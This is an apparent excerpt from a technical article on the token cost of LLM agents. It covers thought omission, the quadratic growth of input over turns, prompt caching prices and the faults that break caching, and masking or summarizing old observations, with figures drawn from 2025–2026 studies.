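Since thoughts differ in value, an agent could write only the useful ones. *Agent-Omit* (Ning, Fang and colleagues, 2026) began by measuring how Qwen3-8B's tokens were divided when it used WebShop, the simulated online shop. Thoughts took up 45.1%, observations 52.2% and actions 2.7%. Thoughts were longest in the first two turns, when the model was planning, while observations took up steadily more tokens as they accumulated.

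To estimate each turn's contribution, the researchers repeatedly ran the agent from that turn to the end of the task. Early thoughts and observations mattered a lot. From late turns, even eight continuations often did worse than one attempt at the whole task, presumably because many of those runs had already gone wrong. The researchers then deleted a single thought at each of the twelve possible turns, one per run, and let the agent finish. Deleting a thought from the middle of a run saved tokens and improved accuracy. Deleting one from the first or last turns hurt, and after a late deletion the model wrote extra text to recover the lost content.

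These measurements come from 200 tasks, of which the unmodified model solved 6.9%, or about fourteen. Per-turn differences based on so few successes are fragile, so the training that followed is better evidence for the pattern. Ning and colleagues marked the turns whose thought or observation the run didn't need, and fine-tuned the model on examples that left out those thoughts and observations. The model learned to write an empty thought, or a command that removes a particular old observation. They then used reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward for solving the task and 20% for the share of tokens saved. A run that failed the task got no reward for saving tokens.

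The table compares the result with the untrained model and with simply deleting its past thoughts. Each cell gives the success rate and the average tokens per run.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Past thoughts deleted, no training | Trained to omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearch (web questions) | 17.8%, 8,281 | 10.3%, 5,234 | 24.6%, 4,356 |
| WebShop | 6.9%, 16,741 | 5.3%, 11,264 | 23.6%, 8,764 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 55.0%, 19,587 | 57.0%, 12,274 | 87.0%, 7,328 |
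| BabyAI (grid navigation) | 60.8%, 19,162 | 52.6%, 13,368 | 84.4%, 6,643 |
| SciWorld (science game) | 2.5%, 17,052 | 2.8%, 11,206 | 18.5%, 9,643 |

Deleting thoughts by a fixed rule saved roughly a third of the tokens but clearly lowered success on two of the five benchmarks. The trained model used about half the tokens or fewer and succeeded more often on all five. It skipped thoughts or observations from three or four turns per run, mostly between turns 3 and 10.

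The higher success rates don't show that omitting text makes an agent more capable, because the trained model had practiced on up to 2,120 tasks from each environment and the untrained one had not. Tool-Light, another training method, which shortens thoughts, also raised WebShop success to 14.6%. The token saving is easier to attribute, because without the reward for omission, reinforcement learning saved no more than the fine-tuning had. But the method removes thoughts and observations together, so the table doesn't show how much of the saving came from thoughts.

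### When a thought earns its tokens

A thought is worth writing when the next action depends on an inference that the context doesn't already state. This is usually the case at the start, when the agent has to divide up the task, and after a result that changes the situation, such as a lock that has just switched. It is also the case when a rule limits what the agent may do. In the middle of a run, the next call often follows from a plan the model has already written, so another thought would only repeat the plan.

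More reasoning can also do harm. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) examined individual runs and found that thinking helped an agent split up questions, choose tools and keep to the user's constraints, but hurt when the agent reasoned its way to a conclusion it should have checked with a tool. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), which trains a model to find the right tools in a large collection, adding a reasoning step before each search lowered the overall score from 0.531 to 0.496. Anthropic found no gain from its think tool when a task needed only one tool call, or several independent calls at once.

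Whether to keep an old thought is a separate decision. Plans, rejected options and conclusions drawn from several results are worth keeping, because otherwise the agent would have to work them out again. A note about something that can change is useful only if the model reasons about it again before relying on it.

Developers can no longer turn thinking off on several current models. Anthropic's service rejects requests to do so on Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, where the model sets the amount of thinking for each request. Developers can lower an "effort" setting, which makes the model think less often and less deeply. They pay the output rate for every thinking token, including the ones they never see.

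## Why does cost grow faster than the number of turns?

The harness sends the whole history again with every request, so a run's total input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Providers charge more for a token that a model writes than for one that it reads, but when an agent works for dozens of turns, nearly all the tokens it uses are input.

### The growth formula

Suppose that the instructions, tool definitions and task take up F tokens, and that each turn adds d tokens of thought, action and observation to the context. The first request then contains F tokens, the second F + d, the third F + 2d, and so on. Adding up the requests gives the input tokens for a run of k turns:

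```
input = F + (F + d) + (F + 2d) + ... + (F + (k-1)d)
      = k·F  +  d·k(k-1)/2
```

The first term counts the fixed beginning of the context, which the model reads once per turn, so this term grows in proportion to the number of turns. The second term counts the history. The model rereads what turn 1 added in all k − 1 later requests, what turn 2 added in k − 2 requests, and so on down to zero for the last turn. These rereads add up to k(k − 1)/2, which is close to k²/2 when k is large.

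The Leeds concert example fits the formula if we count entries instead of tokens. With F = 3 and d = 3, the model reads 3·3 + 3·3 = 18 entries over three turns.

The first published breakdown of this kind comes from May 2023, when Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, analyzed the input of ReAct-style agents. They separated the question Q, the instructions C and the solved examples S, which together make up F, and let every turn j have its own thought, action and observation:

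```
input = k·Q + k·C + k·S + sum over j = 1 ... k-1 of (k-j)·(T_j + A_j + O_j)
```

This version is more general because it allows turns to differ in size. Because of the factor k − j, an observation's cost depends on when it arrives as well as on its length. In a run of forty turns, a 1,700-token file opened at turn 1 adds 66,300 input tokens over the rest of the run, while the same file opened at turn 39 adds 1,700.

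Xu and colleagues called the repeated text redundant and proposed having the model plan all its tool calls before it sees any results. Their S term, which covers the solved examples in the prompt, mattered a lot in 2023, when prompts often contained several. In current agents, tool definitions usually take up that space.

### A run of forty turns

In this example, an agent's instructions, tools and task total F = 10,000 tokens. Each turn adds d = 2,000 tokens, of which 300 are the model's thought and action and 1,700 are the observation.

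| Turns | Input at the last turn | Input over the whole run | Output over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28,000 | 190,000 | 3,000 |
| 20 | 48,000 | 580,000 | 6,000 |
| 40 | 88,000 | 1,960,000 | 12,000 |
| 80 | 168,000 | 7,120,000 | 24,000 |

Over forty turns, the model reads 1.96 million tokens and writes 12,000, a ratio of about 163 to 1. The fixed beginning of the context accounts for 400,000 of the input tokens and the history for the other 1.56 million. Over eighty turns, the input grows 3.6 times, to 7.12 million tokens, while the output only doubles. The input grows by less than a factor of four because the fixed part also only doubles. The fixed part is larger in short runs, but in this example the history exceeds it after eleven turns.

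If each turn added 1,000 tokens instead of 2,000, the forty-turn run would read 1.18 million tokens, 40% fewer. If each turn still added 2,000 tokens but the agent finished in twenty turns, it would read 580,000, 70% fewer. Halving the turns reduces the total more because it shrinks both terms of the formula.

The context window limits the size of each request but does little to limit the total number of tokens the agent reads. With a window of a million tokens, this agent could run for 495 turns before filling it, and by then it would have read nearly 250 million tokens.

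### Checking the formula against real runs

*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang et al., 2026) tested agents that explore Google Street View by turning, zooming and moving. Each turn adds text and usually an image to the context. When Gemini 3 Flash had to find, read or count objects near its starting point, its median request grew from about 1,100 tokens at the first turn to 32,600 at the fortieth. From those two sizes, the formula predicts about 674,000 input tokens for a forty-turn run, 4% more than the 649,000 the median run used.

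Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, derived the same formula and measured how input varies between runs of the same task. Their agents, based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna, repaired computer systems, served simulated customers and carried out business workflows. The harness never shortened the history. A run with 10% more turns read about 14 to 16% more input tokens. With the DeepSeek model, it produced at most about 10% more output tokens.

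They then recalculated the DeepSeek runs as if the harness had sent back only the latest turn of the history. Under that assumption, 10% more turns meant only about 10% more input, which suggests that resending the history makes input grow faster than the number of turns. The calculation used finished runs, and an agent that really lost its history would have acted differently.

### Token use in coding agents

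In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the same pattern on a larger scale. They ran eight models from 2025 four times on each of the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 16,000 runs. The models were three versions of Claude Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. All of them ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness, which carried the full history forward unchanged in these runs.

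On average, fixing a bug took about 3,500 times as many tokens as answering a single code-reasoning question, and about 1,200 times as many as a multi-turn chat about code. The abstract rounds both figures to 1,000. Input tokens accounted for most of the difference. The tasks came from different datasets and differed in difficulty, so these ratios do not measure the effect of the loop alone.

Input tokens grow quadratically with the number of turns, although Bai and colleagues attribute the gap to exponential growth. Under exponential growth, each turn would increase the total by the same percentage. In the example above, each turn adds more tokens than the last but increases the total by a smaller percentage. Turn 41 adds 90,000 tokens to a total of 1.96 million, an increase of 4.6%, while turn 81 adds 170,000 to 7.12 million, an increase of 2.4%.

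The researchers divided each of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs into setup, exploring the code, fixing it, validating the fix and closing out, and compared costs within each phase. Anthropic gives a steep discount on cache reads, meaning text the model has already processed, and charges more for new input and much more for output. Averaged over all the bugs, cache reads were still the largest item in every phase, in dollars as well as in tokens, because the model reread so much text.

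Cache reads added a steadily rising amount to the cost of each turn. In one 31-turn run that the researchers traced in detail, the most expensive turns were those that brought new material into the context, when the agent opened files, ran tests, wrote a script or composed its final summary. New material therefore costs the full price when it arrives and the discounted cache-read price on every later turn.

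### Differences between runs of the same task

In the most extreme case Bai and colleagues report, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another run on the same bug. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

A modest difference in the number of turns can produce that average. In the example with F = 10,000 and d = 2,000, the model reads almost exactly twice as many tokens in a run of 58 turns as in a run of 40. A thirtyfold difference would take 238 turns, about six times as many as 40, which is possible when an agent keeps going without making progress.

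More expensive runs were not reliably more successful. The researchers ranked the four runs on each bug by cost and compared how often each rank succeeded. Success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, the agent repeated views and edits of the same files much more often. Each repeated view adds another copy of the file to the context, which the model rereads on every later turn.

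The comparison suggests that a run already well above its usual cost is unlikely to produce better work. It does not prove that the extra tokens lowered the chance of success. An agent that has misunderstood the bug will also keep searching, so failure can cause the high cost.

Models also differed in how much they read. On the same tasks, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. The ranking by token use stayed much the same on the 230 bugs that every model fixed, so the gap doesn't come from some models attempting harder problems. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 viewed and edited fewer files. Around half of the more expensive models' file actions repeated an earlier action on the same file.

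All the models tended to use more tokens on the 100 bugs that none of them fixed. The increase was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about two million for Kimi K2. The researchers suspect that models have no reliable way to recognize a hopeless task and stop early. A turn limit or token budget in the harness is a crude way to stop such runs.

The cost of a run is hard to predict. Bai and colleagues had each model inspect the code and estimate the tokens it would need. The estimates correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use, at 0.39 at best, and were systematically too low, especially for input tokens. One likely reason is that a model has to guess how many turns it will take, and because cost grows faster than the number of turns, an error in that guess leads to a larger error in the estimate. Experts' ratings of difficulty were also a weak guide. Of the bugs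 they expected to take less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average bug in the group rated at over an hour.

A trial run makes an agent's cost easier to predict. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the Kimi K3 model 2,700 times on five bugs, varying the wording of the task description and using three levels of thinking effort. After one 11-cent run on a new bug, the cost under the other descriptions and effort levels could be predicted with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without the trial run.

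### What adds turns

*TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) recalculated the cost of 600 published coding runs from two harnesses and two models, with discounts for cached input. The median run length was between 60 and 134 turns, depending on the harness and model. The number of turns explained 84% of the variance in the logarithm of cost, and the average size of an observation explained 4%.

Part of that result is expected, since every extra turn adds to the bill. Kumar also did not test whether an agent could take fewer turns and still fix the bug. But the figures fit the comparison above, in which halving the turns saved more than halving what each turn adds.

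Zhou and colleagues studied one source of extra turns, the instructions that developers write for agents. They tested three programs that automatically rewrite these instructions and keep a new version if the agent solves more practice tasks with it. Across sixteen rewritten versions, the agents read about 16% more input tokens than with the original instructions, but their success rate on new tasks was only 0.1 percentage points higher.

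Much of the increase came from the behavior the new rules required. Of the 337 rules that the programs added for DeepSeek's model, about half required the agent to recheck its work, and none required it to read less. Extra turns accounted for 73% of the increase in input, and the longer instructions accounted for 21%. A one-sentence rule adds little to the context, but if it causes three more checks, the agent rereads its whole history three more times.

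Other rules required the agent to do one thing at a time. Originally, 56% of the calls that changed data in the business workflows shared a turn with another such call. With the rewritten instructions, at most 0.3% did. These rules were reasonable because two simultaneous changes could overwrite each other, but they also spread the calls over more turns. Zhou and colleagues calculate that packing the calls into turns as densely as before would have roughly halved the increase in input on this benchmark. Independent lookups don't carry this risk, so an agent can save turns by requesting several of them in one reply.

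### Systems with less rereading

Input makes up a much smaller share of the tokens in some systems. Salim and Khatoonabadi (2026), in *Tokenomics*, recorded the tokens used by ChatDev, which simulates a software company. Several GPT-5 agents with different roles design, write, review and test a program in successive stages. Over 30 small projects, from a Fibonacci calculator to a chess game, input made up 53.9% of the tokens on average, visible output 24.4% and reasoning 21.6%.

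The model therefore read only slightly more than it wrote, compared with 163 tokens read per token written in the forty-turn example. Kumar attributes this to ChatDev passing work through a fixed series of stages instead of sending one growing history back to the model. When the agents wrote the first version of the code, input was only 6.9% of the tokens, because they turned a short design into a long program. The stage in which a programmer and a reviewer repeatedly discussed the code used the most tokens, 59.4% of the total on average, and input made up 51.4% of that stage's tokens.

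Salim and Khatoonabadi still regard repeatedly passing code between agents as a major inefficiency. Their results come from one system, one model and small new programs. Bai and colleagues tested agents that had to find their way around large existing projects, which involves much more reading.

A token type's share of the total tokens can differ greatly from its share of the bill. In Smékal's runs, output was only 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, because the provider served 96.3% of the input from its cache at a discount. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, Bai and colleagues found that cache reads accounted for more of the cost than output. Smékal notes that the split depends on the provider's prices and on how much of the input comes from the cache, so neither result carries over directly to another model. Cost still rose with the number of turns, with a correlation of 0.95 between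 their logarithms among the solved runs.

### Sessions that span many tasks

Benchmarks usually start each task with an empty history. In everyday use, people often give an agent several tasks in the same session, and everything from the earlier tasks stays in the context, so each new task starts with a much larger F in the formula. With d = 2,000, a ten-turn task reads 190,000 tokens if F is 10,000 and 3.09 million if F is 300,000, about sixteen times as many.

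*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, which covered 752 tasks in 42 sessions and almost a billion tokens. Cache reads made up 94.8% of the tokens and output 0.4%, so the model read about 260 cached tokens for each token it wrote. Over a session, the cached input per turn grew from 70,000 tokens in the first tenth to 372,000 in the last. Within a single task it grew only 1.4-fold, so most of the growth came from history carried over between tasks.

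Even simple questions became expensive. When the engineer asked the agent to explain something, it used no tools in 73% of cases, yet the median explanation request used 182,000 tokens. These numbers come from one person, but other heavy users have long contexts too. At the company studied in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), requests from Claude Code to Claude Opus averaged about 480,000 input tokens, 99.3% of which came from the cache.

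Such totals are easy to undercount. Anthropic's interface lists cached and uncached input separately, and the uncached part was only 0.017% of all tokens in the engineer's logs. Adding up only uncached input and output would have missed more than 99% of the tokens. The main session's log also records only the last request from each helper agent that the main agent starts. When Vartziotis and colleagues included the helpers' other requests, their token count rose tenfold.

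The researchers estimate that starting every task with a fresh context would have cut energy use by about 60%. Nobody has checked their energy model against measurements on contexts this long. The estimate also assumes that the agent would have done the same work without its history, but it would have had to reread some files.

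## How much does prompt caching save?

With prompt caching, the provider stores the results of processing a prompt and charges less when a later request reuses them. If reused text is billed at a tenth of the normal price, the forty-turn run from the previous section costs 83% less. To get that saving, the harness must leave the earlier text unchanged and send each request before the cache expires.

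### What the provider stores

A model first processes the prompt, a phase called prefill, and then writes the reply one token at a time, a phase called decoding. During prefill, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process a later token, the layer compares it with the keys of all the tokens before it and blends their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. This operation, called attention, is how earlier text influences later text.

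A token's key and value depend only on the token and the text before it. If two prompts share their first 20,000 tokens and differ at the next one, the provider can load the keys and values of those 20,000 tokens from storage. It has to recompute the keys and values of everything after them, even if the rest of the text is the same. OpenAI says its cache stores the keys and values, not the tokens themselves.

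An append-only agent loop works well with prompt caching because each call needs to fully process only the latest thought, action and observation. Editing an old observation means everything from the edit onward must be processed again.

The match covers everything the model reads, in the order the provider arranges it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives that order as tool definitions, system message, then conversation, so a harness that changes one tool's description mid-run loses the entire cache. Anthropic and OpenAI now both let a harness add a tool in a later message, which leaves the beginning of the prompt unchanged. Switching models also loses the cache, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* warns of a slow, uncached turn after every switch.

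### What a cached token costs

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, write the cost of a run as

```
cost = U + c·C + p·O
```

U, C and O are the total numbers of uncached input, cached input and output tokens over all requests. The prices of a cached input token (c) and an output token (p) are relative to that of an uncached input token, so a run with a cost of 300,000 costs as much as 300,000 uncached input tokens. In the price lists that Yang and colleagues cite, c is between 0.025 and 0.1, and p is 5 or 6.

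The table gives current prices from Anthropic, from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and from Google. Cache-write prices are also relative to uncached input.

| Model | Uncached input, per million tokens | Cached input (c) | Output (p) | Cache write | Lifetime of an entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | 0.025 | 5 | 1.25 or 2 | 5 minutes or 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | 0.05 | 5 | 1.25 or 2 | 5 minutes or 1 hour |
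| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | 0.05 | 5 | 1.25 or 2.5 | at least 30 minutes or 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | 0.1 | 5 | 1.25 or 2.5 | at least 30 minutes or 12 hours |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | 0.1 | 5 | hourly storage charge | set by storage |

The write price replaces the normal input price for tokens the provider stores. With the shorter lifetime, a write costs 25% more than normal input. The first reuse recovers that extra cost, because a cached read saves at least 90% of the normal input price. OpenAI calculates that sending the same text ten times costs 2.15 times its normal input price with caching, at c = 0.1, and 10 times without. Google instead charges for storage, at $0.50 per million tokens per hour for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its prices for that model double on 1 January 2027.

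Anthropic's default cache lifetime of five minutes is short for an agent. The five minutes begin when the request starts, so if the model takes four minutes to write its reply, the next request must start within about a minute. Each reuse resets the lifetime at no extra charge. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* warns that agents may wait longer than five minutes for a tool or a helper agent to finish, so the cache entry can expire. OpenAI's cache entries last at least 30 minutes after each use by default.

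Some models also charge more per token for long prompts. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 for longer ones, and its cached price also rises fivefold. The run in the next example would pass 100,000 tokens at turn 47.

### The forty-turn run with caching

In the earlier example, the instructions, tools and task take up 10,000 tokens, and each turn adds 2,000, of which the model writes 300. The first request is all new. Each of the other 39 requests adds 2,000 new tokens to text that the provider has already stored.

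```
uncached input   U = 10,000 + 39 × 2,000          =    88,000
cached input     C = 1,960,000 - 88,000           = 1,872,000
output           O = 40 × 300                     =    12,000

cost = 88,000 + 0.1 × 1,872,000 + 5 × 12,000      =   335,200
```

Without caching, the same run costs 2,020,000. Cached reads still make up 56% of the smaller bill, new input 26% and output 18%.

The next table repeats the calculation for eighty turns and for other prices.

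| Cached input (c) | Cache write | 40 turns | 80 turns | 80 turns relative to 40 | Share of cached reads at 40 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no caching | none | 2,020,000 | 7,240,000 | 3.6 | none |
| 0.1 | no surcharge | 335,200 | 983,200 | 2.9 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 357,200 | 1,025,200 | 2.9 | 52% |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 263,600 | 677,600 | 2.6 | 36% |
| 0.025 | 1.25 | 216,800 | 503,800 | 2.3 | 22% |

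Caching multiplies the quadratic part of the cost by c but does not remove it, so doubling the number of turns still more than doubles the cost, and rereading makes up most of the cost of a long enough run. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices (last row), cached reads are 22% of the cost at 40 turns and 56% at 200. The 40-turn run costs about $1.73 with caching and $16.16 without it.

Yang and colleagues cite a collection of 8,058 real Claude Code and Codex sessions in which 95.6% of the input came from the cache, compared with 95.5% in the example. At c = 0.1 and p = 5, cached input accounts for 61% of those sessions' cost, uncached input for 28% and output for 11%, which is close to the split in the actual bills. By these shares, the same tokens would have cost about six and a half times as much without the cache discount.

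### A test with four models

In *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), Lumer, Nizar and colleagues measured the savings in January 2026 with an agent that answers research questions by searching the web. Its system message was 10,000 tokens long. They tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro under four conditions. They ran 40 sessions for each combination of model and condition, each with a different question.

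The experiments controlled what the provider could reuse by inserting random identifiers into the prompt, because the cache match ends at the first one. The baseline had an identifier at the very beginning, which prevented all caching. The second condition had one at the end of the system message, so only that message could be reused. The third also had one after every tool result, to keep the results out of the cache, and the fourth had no identifiers. Each cell below gives the reduction in cost and then the reduction in the time to first token, which is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the reply. A negative number means that the wait grew.

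| Model | Everything cached | Only the system message | Tool results excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.3%, 9.5% | 81.4%, 10.5% | 79.6%, 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8%, 21.8% | 78.5%, 22.9% | 78.1%, 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3%, 6.0% | 41.4%, 6.1% | 27.8%, −2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 47.8%, −8.8% | 45.9%, 30.9% | 46.8%, 28.1% |

Much of the difference between models comes from the size of the discount. Cached input was discounted by 90% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but by only 50% for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a 90% discount but saved about half as much as GPT-5.2, possibly because Google's automatic caching does not guarantee savings.

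Lumer and colleagues recommend caching only stable content such as the system message, because tool results differ from session to session. This advice depends on their setup, which must have had very little history. With a 90% discount, caching the system message alone can save 81% only if that message accounted for at least nine tenths of the original cost. In the forty-turn example, caching only the 10,000 fixed tokens would reduce the cost from 2.02 million to 1.67 million, a saving of 17% instead of 83%. Caching tool results helps even if no other session can use them, because the agent rereads them on every later turn of the same session. OpenAI's guide also notes that reusing a growing history can save more than caching the initial instructions.

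Lumer and colleagues also varied the length of the system message from 500 to 50,000 tokens. At 50,000 tokens, caching cut the cost of a GPT-5.2 session by 89%, from 25.3 cents to 2.9 cents, and that of a GPT-4o session by 54%. A half-price discount on cached tokens can save at most 50%, so the GPT-4o sessions being compared must also have differed in length. Varying the number of tool calls from 3 to 50 barely changed the percentage saved, which is again consistent with the history being small compared with the system message.

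### Time to first token

Caching shortens prefill, so it reduces waiting time more for longer prompts. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*, which introduced the feature for Claude 3.5 models, reported that the wait fell from 11.5 to 2.4 seconds for a prompt with 100,000 cached tokens, and from 1.6 to 1.1 seconds for one with 10,000. Lumer and colleagues found the same trend in GPT-4o, where the wait fell from 4.3 to 1.7 seconds with a 50,000-token system message.

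At 10,000 tokens their results were mixed. GPT-4o answered 31% sooner when only the system message was reusable and 9% later when everything was. They suspect that the time spent storing new tool results on every turn cancelled the benefit. They did not test this, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained over 20% in every condition. Their measurements were also noisy. With a 500-token system message, too short for the providers to cache, three of the four models appeared 10 to 18% slower with caching than without. Several of the gains in the table are no larger than these apparent slowdowns.

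Cached tokens also take some time to process. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the load that ten kinds of agent put on servers. They explain that each new token must still attend to all the cached ones, so the attention work for a request with U new and C cached tokens grows roughly with U(C + U). In the forty-turn example, the second and fortieth requests each add 2,000 tokens, but the fortieth takes about seven times as much attention work. Caching still cuts the fortieth request's attention work by a factor of 44. In a coding run that Chang and colleagues traced, prefill time rose slowly with the total context and jumped whenever a turn added a long observation.

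Caching speeds up only the prefill part of a turn. Generating the reply and running tools take as long as before. In five of the ten applications, tools and their environments took at least as much of the running time as the model. For an agent that spends most of its time running experiments or operating a desktop, caching lowers the cost but hardly reduces the running time.

### Pauses that outlast the cache

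An agent in everyday use has to wait for a person to approve an action or type the next instruction, while an agent in a benchmark takes its next turn immediately. Chang and colleagues analyzed one day of traffic (35,037 sessions) from a deployed coding agent whose cache entries expired after five minutes. Most of the pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, and 59.4% of the sessions lost their cache at least once.

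After a cache entry expires, the provider has to process and store the whole history again. Chang and colleagues priced the traffic at Claude Opus 4.6 rates, where writing a token to the cache costs 12.5 times as much as reading it. Expired entries caused 55.9% of all cache writes and 31.5% of the total cost. At step 261 of one session, the model read 166,721 tokens of context and wrote 151. Reading that context from the cache costs about 8 cents, and writing it again costs $1.04.

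Cheaper cache reads on newer models make an expiry relatively more expensive. On Claude Fable 5.2, a cache write costs 50 times as much as a read. If the entry expires just before the last turn of the forty-turn run, it adds about 84 cents to a run that would otherwise cost $1.73. Using the one-hour lifetime throughout would add 53 cents, which saves money if it prevents that expiry but is wasted if the run never pauses. OpenAI's default 30-minute cache lifetime would have covered most of the pauses that Chang and colleagues observed.

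### How a harness loses the cache

The saving depends on how the harness builds its prompts. Chang and colleagues measured cache hit rates of up to 99% for Claude Code, which keeps its instructions fixed and appends everything else. The rate was 1% or lower for an agent that writes research reports and assembles a different context at each step. Running such an agent costs close to the full input price, whatever discount the provider offers.

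A harness designed to append can also break the match by accident. The instructions in the Leeds concert example begin with "Today is Monday 7 December 2026", which stays the same all day. If that line also gave the time to the second, every request would differ from the previous one near the beginning, and nothing after that point would match. With Anthropic's automatic caching, all the input would incur the write surcharge and none would be read from the cache at the lower price. The forty-turn run would cost about 2.51 million units, 24% more than with no caching.

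Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Silent and Costly*, found this mistake and seven others in real agents. They searched 148,947 accepted code changes in ten popular open-source projects, including OpenClaw, OpenHands and Cline, and found 120 that fixed a fault in prompt caching.

| Fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| Caching depends on a fixed list of model names, and a new or renamed model is not on it | 37 |
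| Caching works, but the harness miscounts or misreports the cached tokens | 23 |
| The harness rebuilds the beginning of the prompt in a different order or form | 15 |
| The beginning contains a value that changes, such as the time | 13 |
| The request contains a caching instruction that the provider does not accept | 10 |
| The same content comes out as different text, for example because its fields are unsorted | 10 |
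| A later turn rewrites history that an earlier one had cached | 9 |
| The caching instruction is attached to a message that changes | 3 |

In an example of the most common fault, the coding agent Cline switched caching on only for models whose names began with "claude" or contained "anthropic". After a Gemini model was renamed, it no longer passed this check, and users paid full price for its input. In another project, Hermes-Agent, a component that rebuilt the system message on every turn raised costs by roughly 75%.

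Of the 120 faults, 108 produced no error message, and the agent kept giving correct answers. Of these, 86 showed only as a higher bill or a longer wait, and the other 22 gave developers wrong figures for cache use. Since the sample contains only faults that somebody noticed and repaired, silent faults are probably more common than these counts suggest. Most of the repairs were small. For example, PrivateGPT, a program for questioning one's own documents, had put the exact time at the front of its system message, and its developer replaced it with just the date.

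Zhang and colleagues then wrote a program to find these faults in source code and ran it on 571 other agent projects. It reported 37 faults, 32 of them real, including one in Anthropic's C# development kit. In n8n, a widely used automation tool, it found a timestamp accurate to the millisecond before the cached system message.

A harness can also detect most of these faults while it runs, because providers return the number of cached tokens with every reply. From the second turn of an append-only loop onward, that number should be close to the length of the previous request. If it stays at zero or drops suddenly mid-run, either a cache entry has expired or something near the beginning of the prompt has changed.

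## Does removing old observations make a run cheaper?

Removing an old observation shortens every later request, but it also breaks the prompt cache from that point on, so the provider must reprocess everything after it at full price. With cached input at a tenth of the normal price or less, a removal saves money only if it deletes a lot of text at once and the run continues long enough afterward. Agents also tend to take extra turns when old results disappear, and those turns can cost more than the removal saved.

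Coding agents often remove history. Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Savings*, cite a trace of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions, in which the sessions that needed compaction accounted for 44.2% of all tokens. The median compaction deleted 72.8% of the context.

### Masking and summarization

Observation masking replaces old observations with a short placeholder and keeps every thought and action. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, define it with one parameter, a window of M turns. If r, a and o are the thought, action and observation of a turn, then at turn t the model reads each earlier turn i as

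```
(r_i, a_i, o_i)            if i ≥ t - M
(r_i, a_i, placeholder)    if i < t - M
```

The placeholder is a note such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity." With M = 10, the model receives the ten latest observations in full. The window moves forward one turn with each request, so this version is also called rolling masking. The context still grows, but only by a thought, an action and a placeholder per turn.

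Summarization has two parameters, N and M. When N + M unsummarized turns have accumulated, the harness has a model condense the oldest N of them, together with the previous summary, into a new summary. The latest M turns stay unchanged. With N = 21 and M = 10, the first summary comes after 31 turns and a new one follows every 21 turns. The context shrinks each time, so it stays bounded however long the run lasts. However, each summary requires an extra model call and may leave out something the agent needs later.

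Masking targets observations because they take up most of the context. In preliminary runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding harness, Lindenbauer and colleagues found that observations made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn.

### A test in which masking halved the cost

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared the two methods against an unmanaged context on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified. They ran SWE-agent with a limit of 250 turns and set M = 10 for both methods and N = 21 for the summaries. Each cell gives the average cost per bug and the share of bugs solved.

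| Model | Unmanaged | Masking | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | $1.12, 17.0% | $0.55, 15.0% | $0.50, 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | $0.51, 23.0% | $0.46, 24.6% | $0.51, 24.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | $1.29, 53.4% | $0.61, 54.8% | $0.64, 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.41, 32.8% | $0.18, 35.6% | $0.24, 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | $0.56, 40.4% | $0.24, 36.4% | $0.25, 31.4% |

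Masking cut the cost by more than half in four of the five rows. Qwen3-32B with thinking saved little because its median run lasted only 15 turns, so there were few observations to mask and most runs ended before the first summary. Most differences in solve rate were within the noise. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, whose solve rate fell 4 points with masking and 9 points with summaries.

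The summaries cost more to produce and were no better for solving bugs. The extra calls to write them made up as much as 7.2% of the cost, partly because each call reads history in a form that the provider has not cached. Agents also ran longer with summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 52 turns with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with neither. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to give up.

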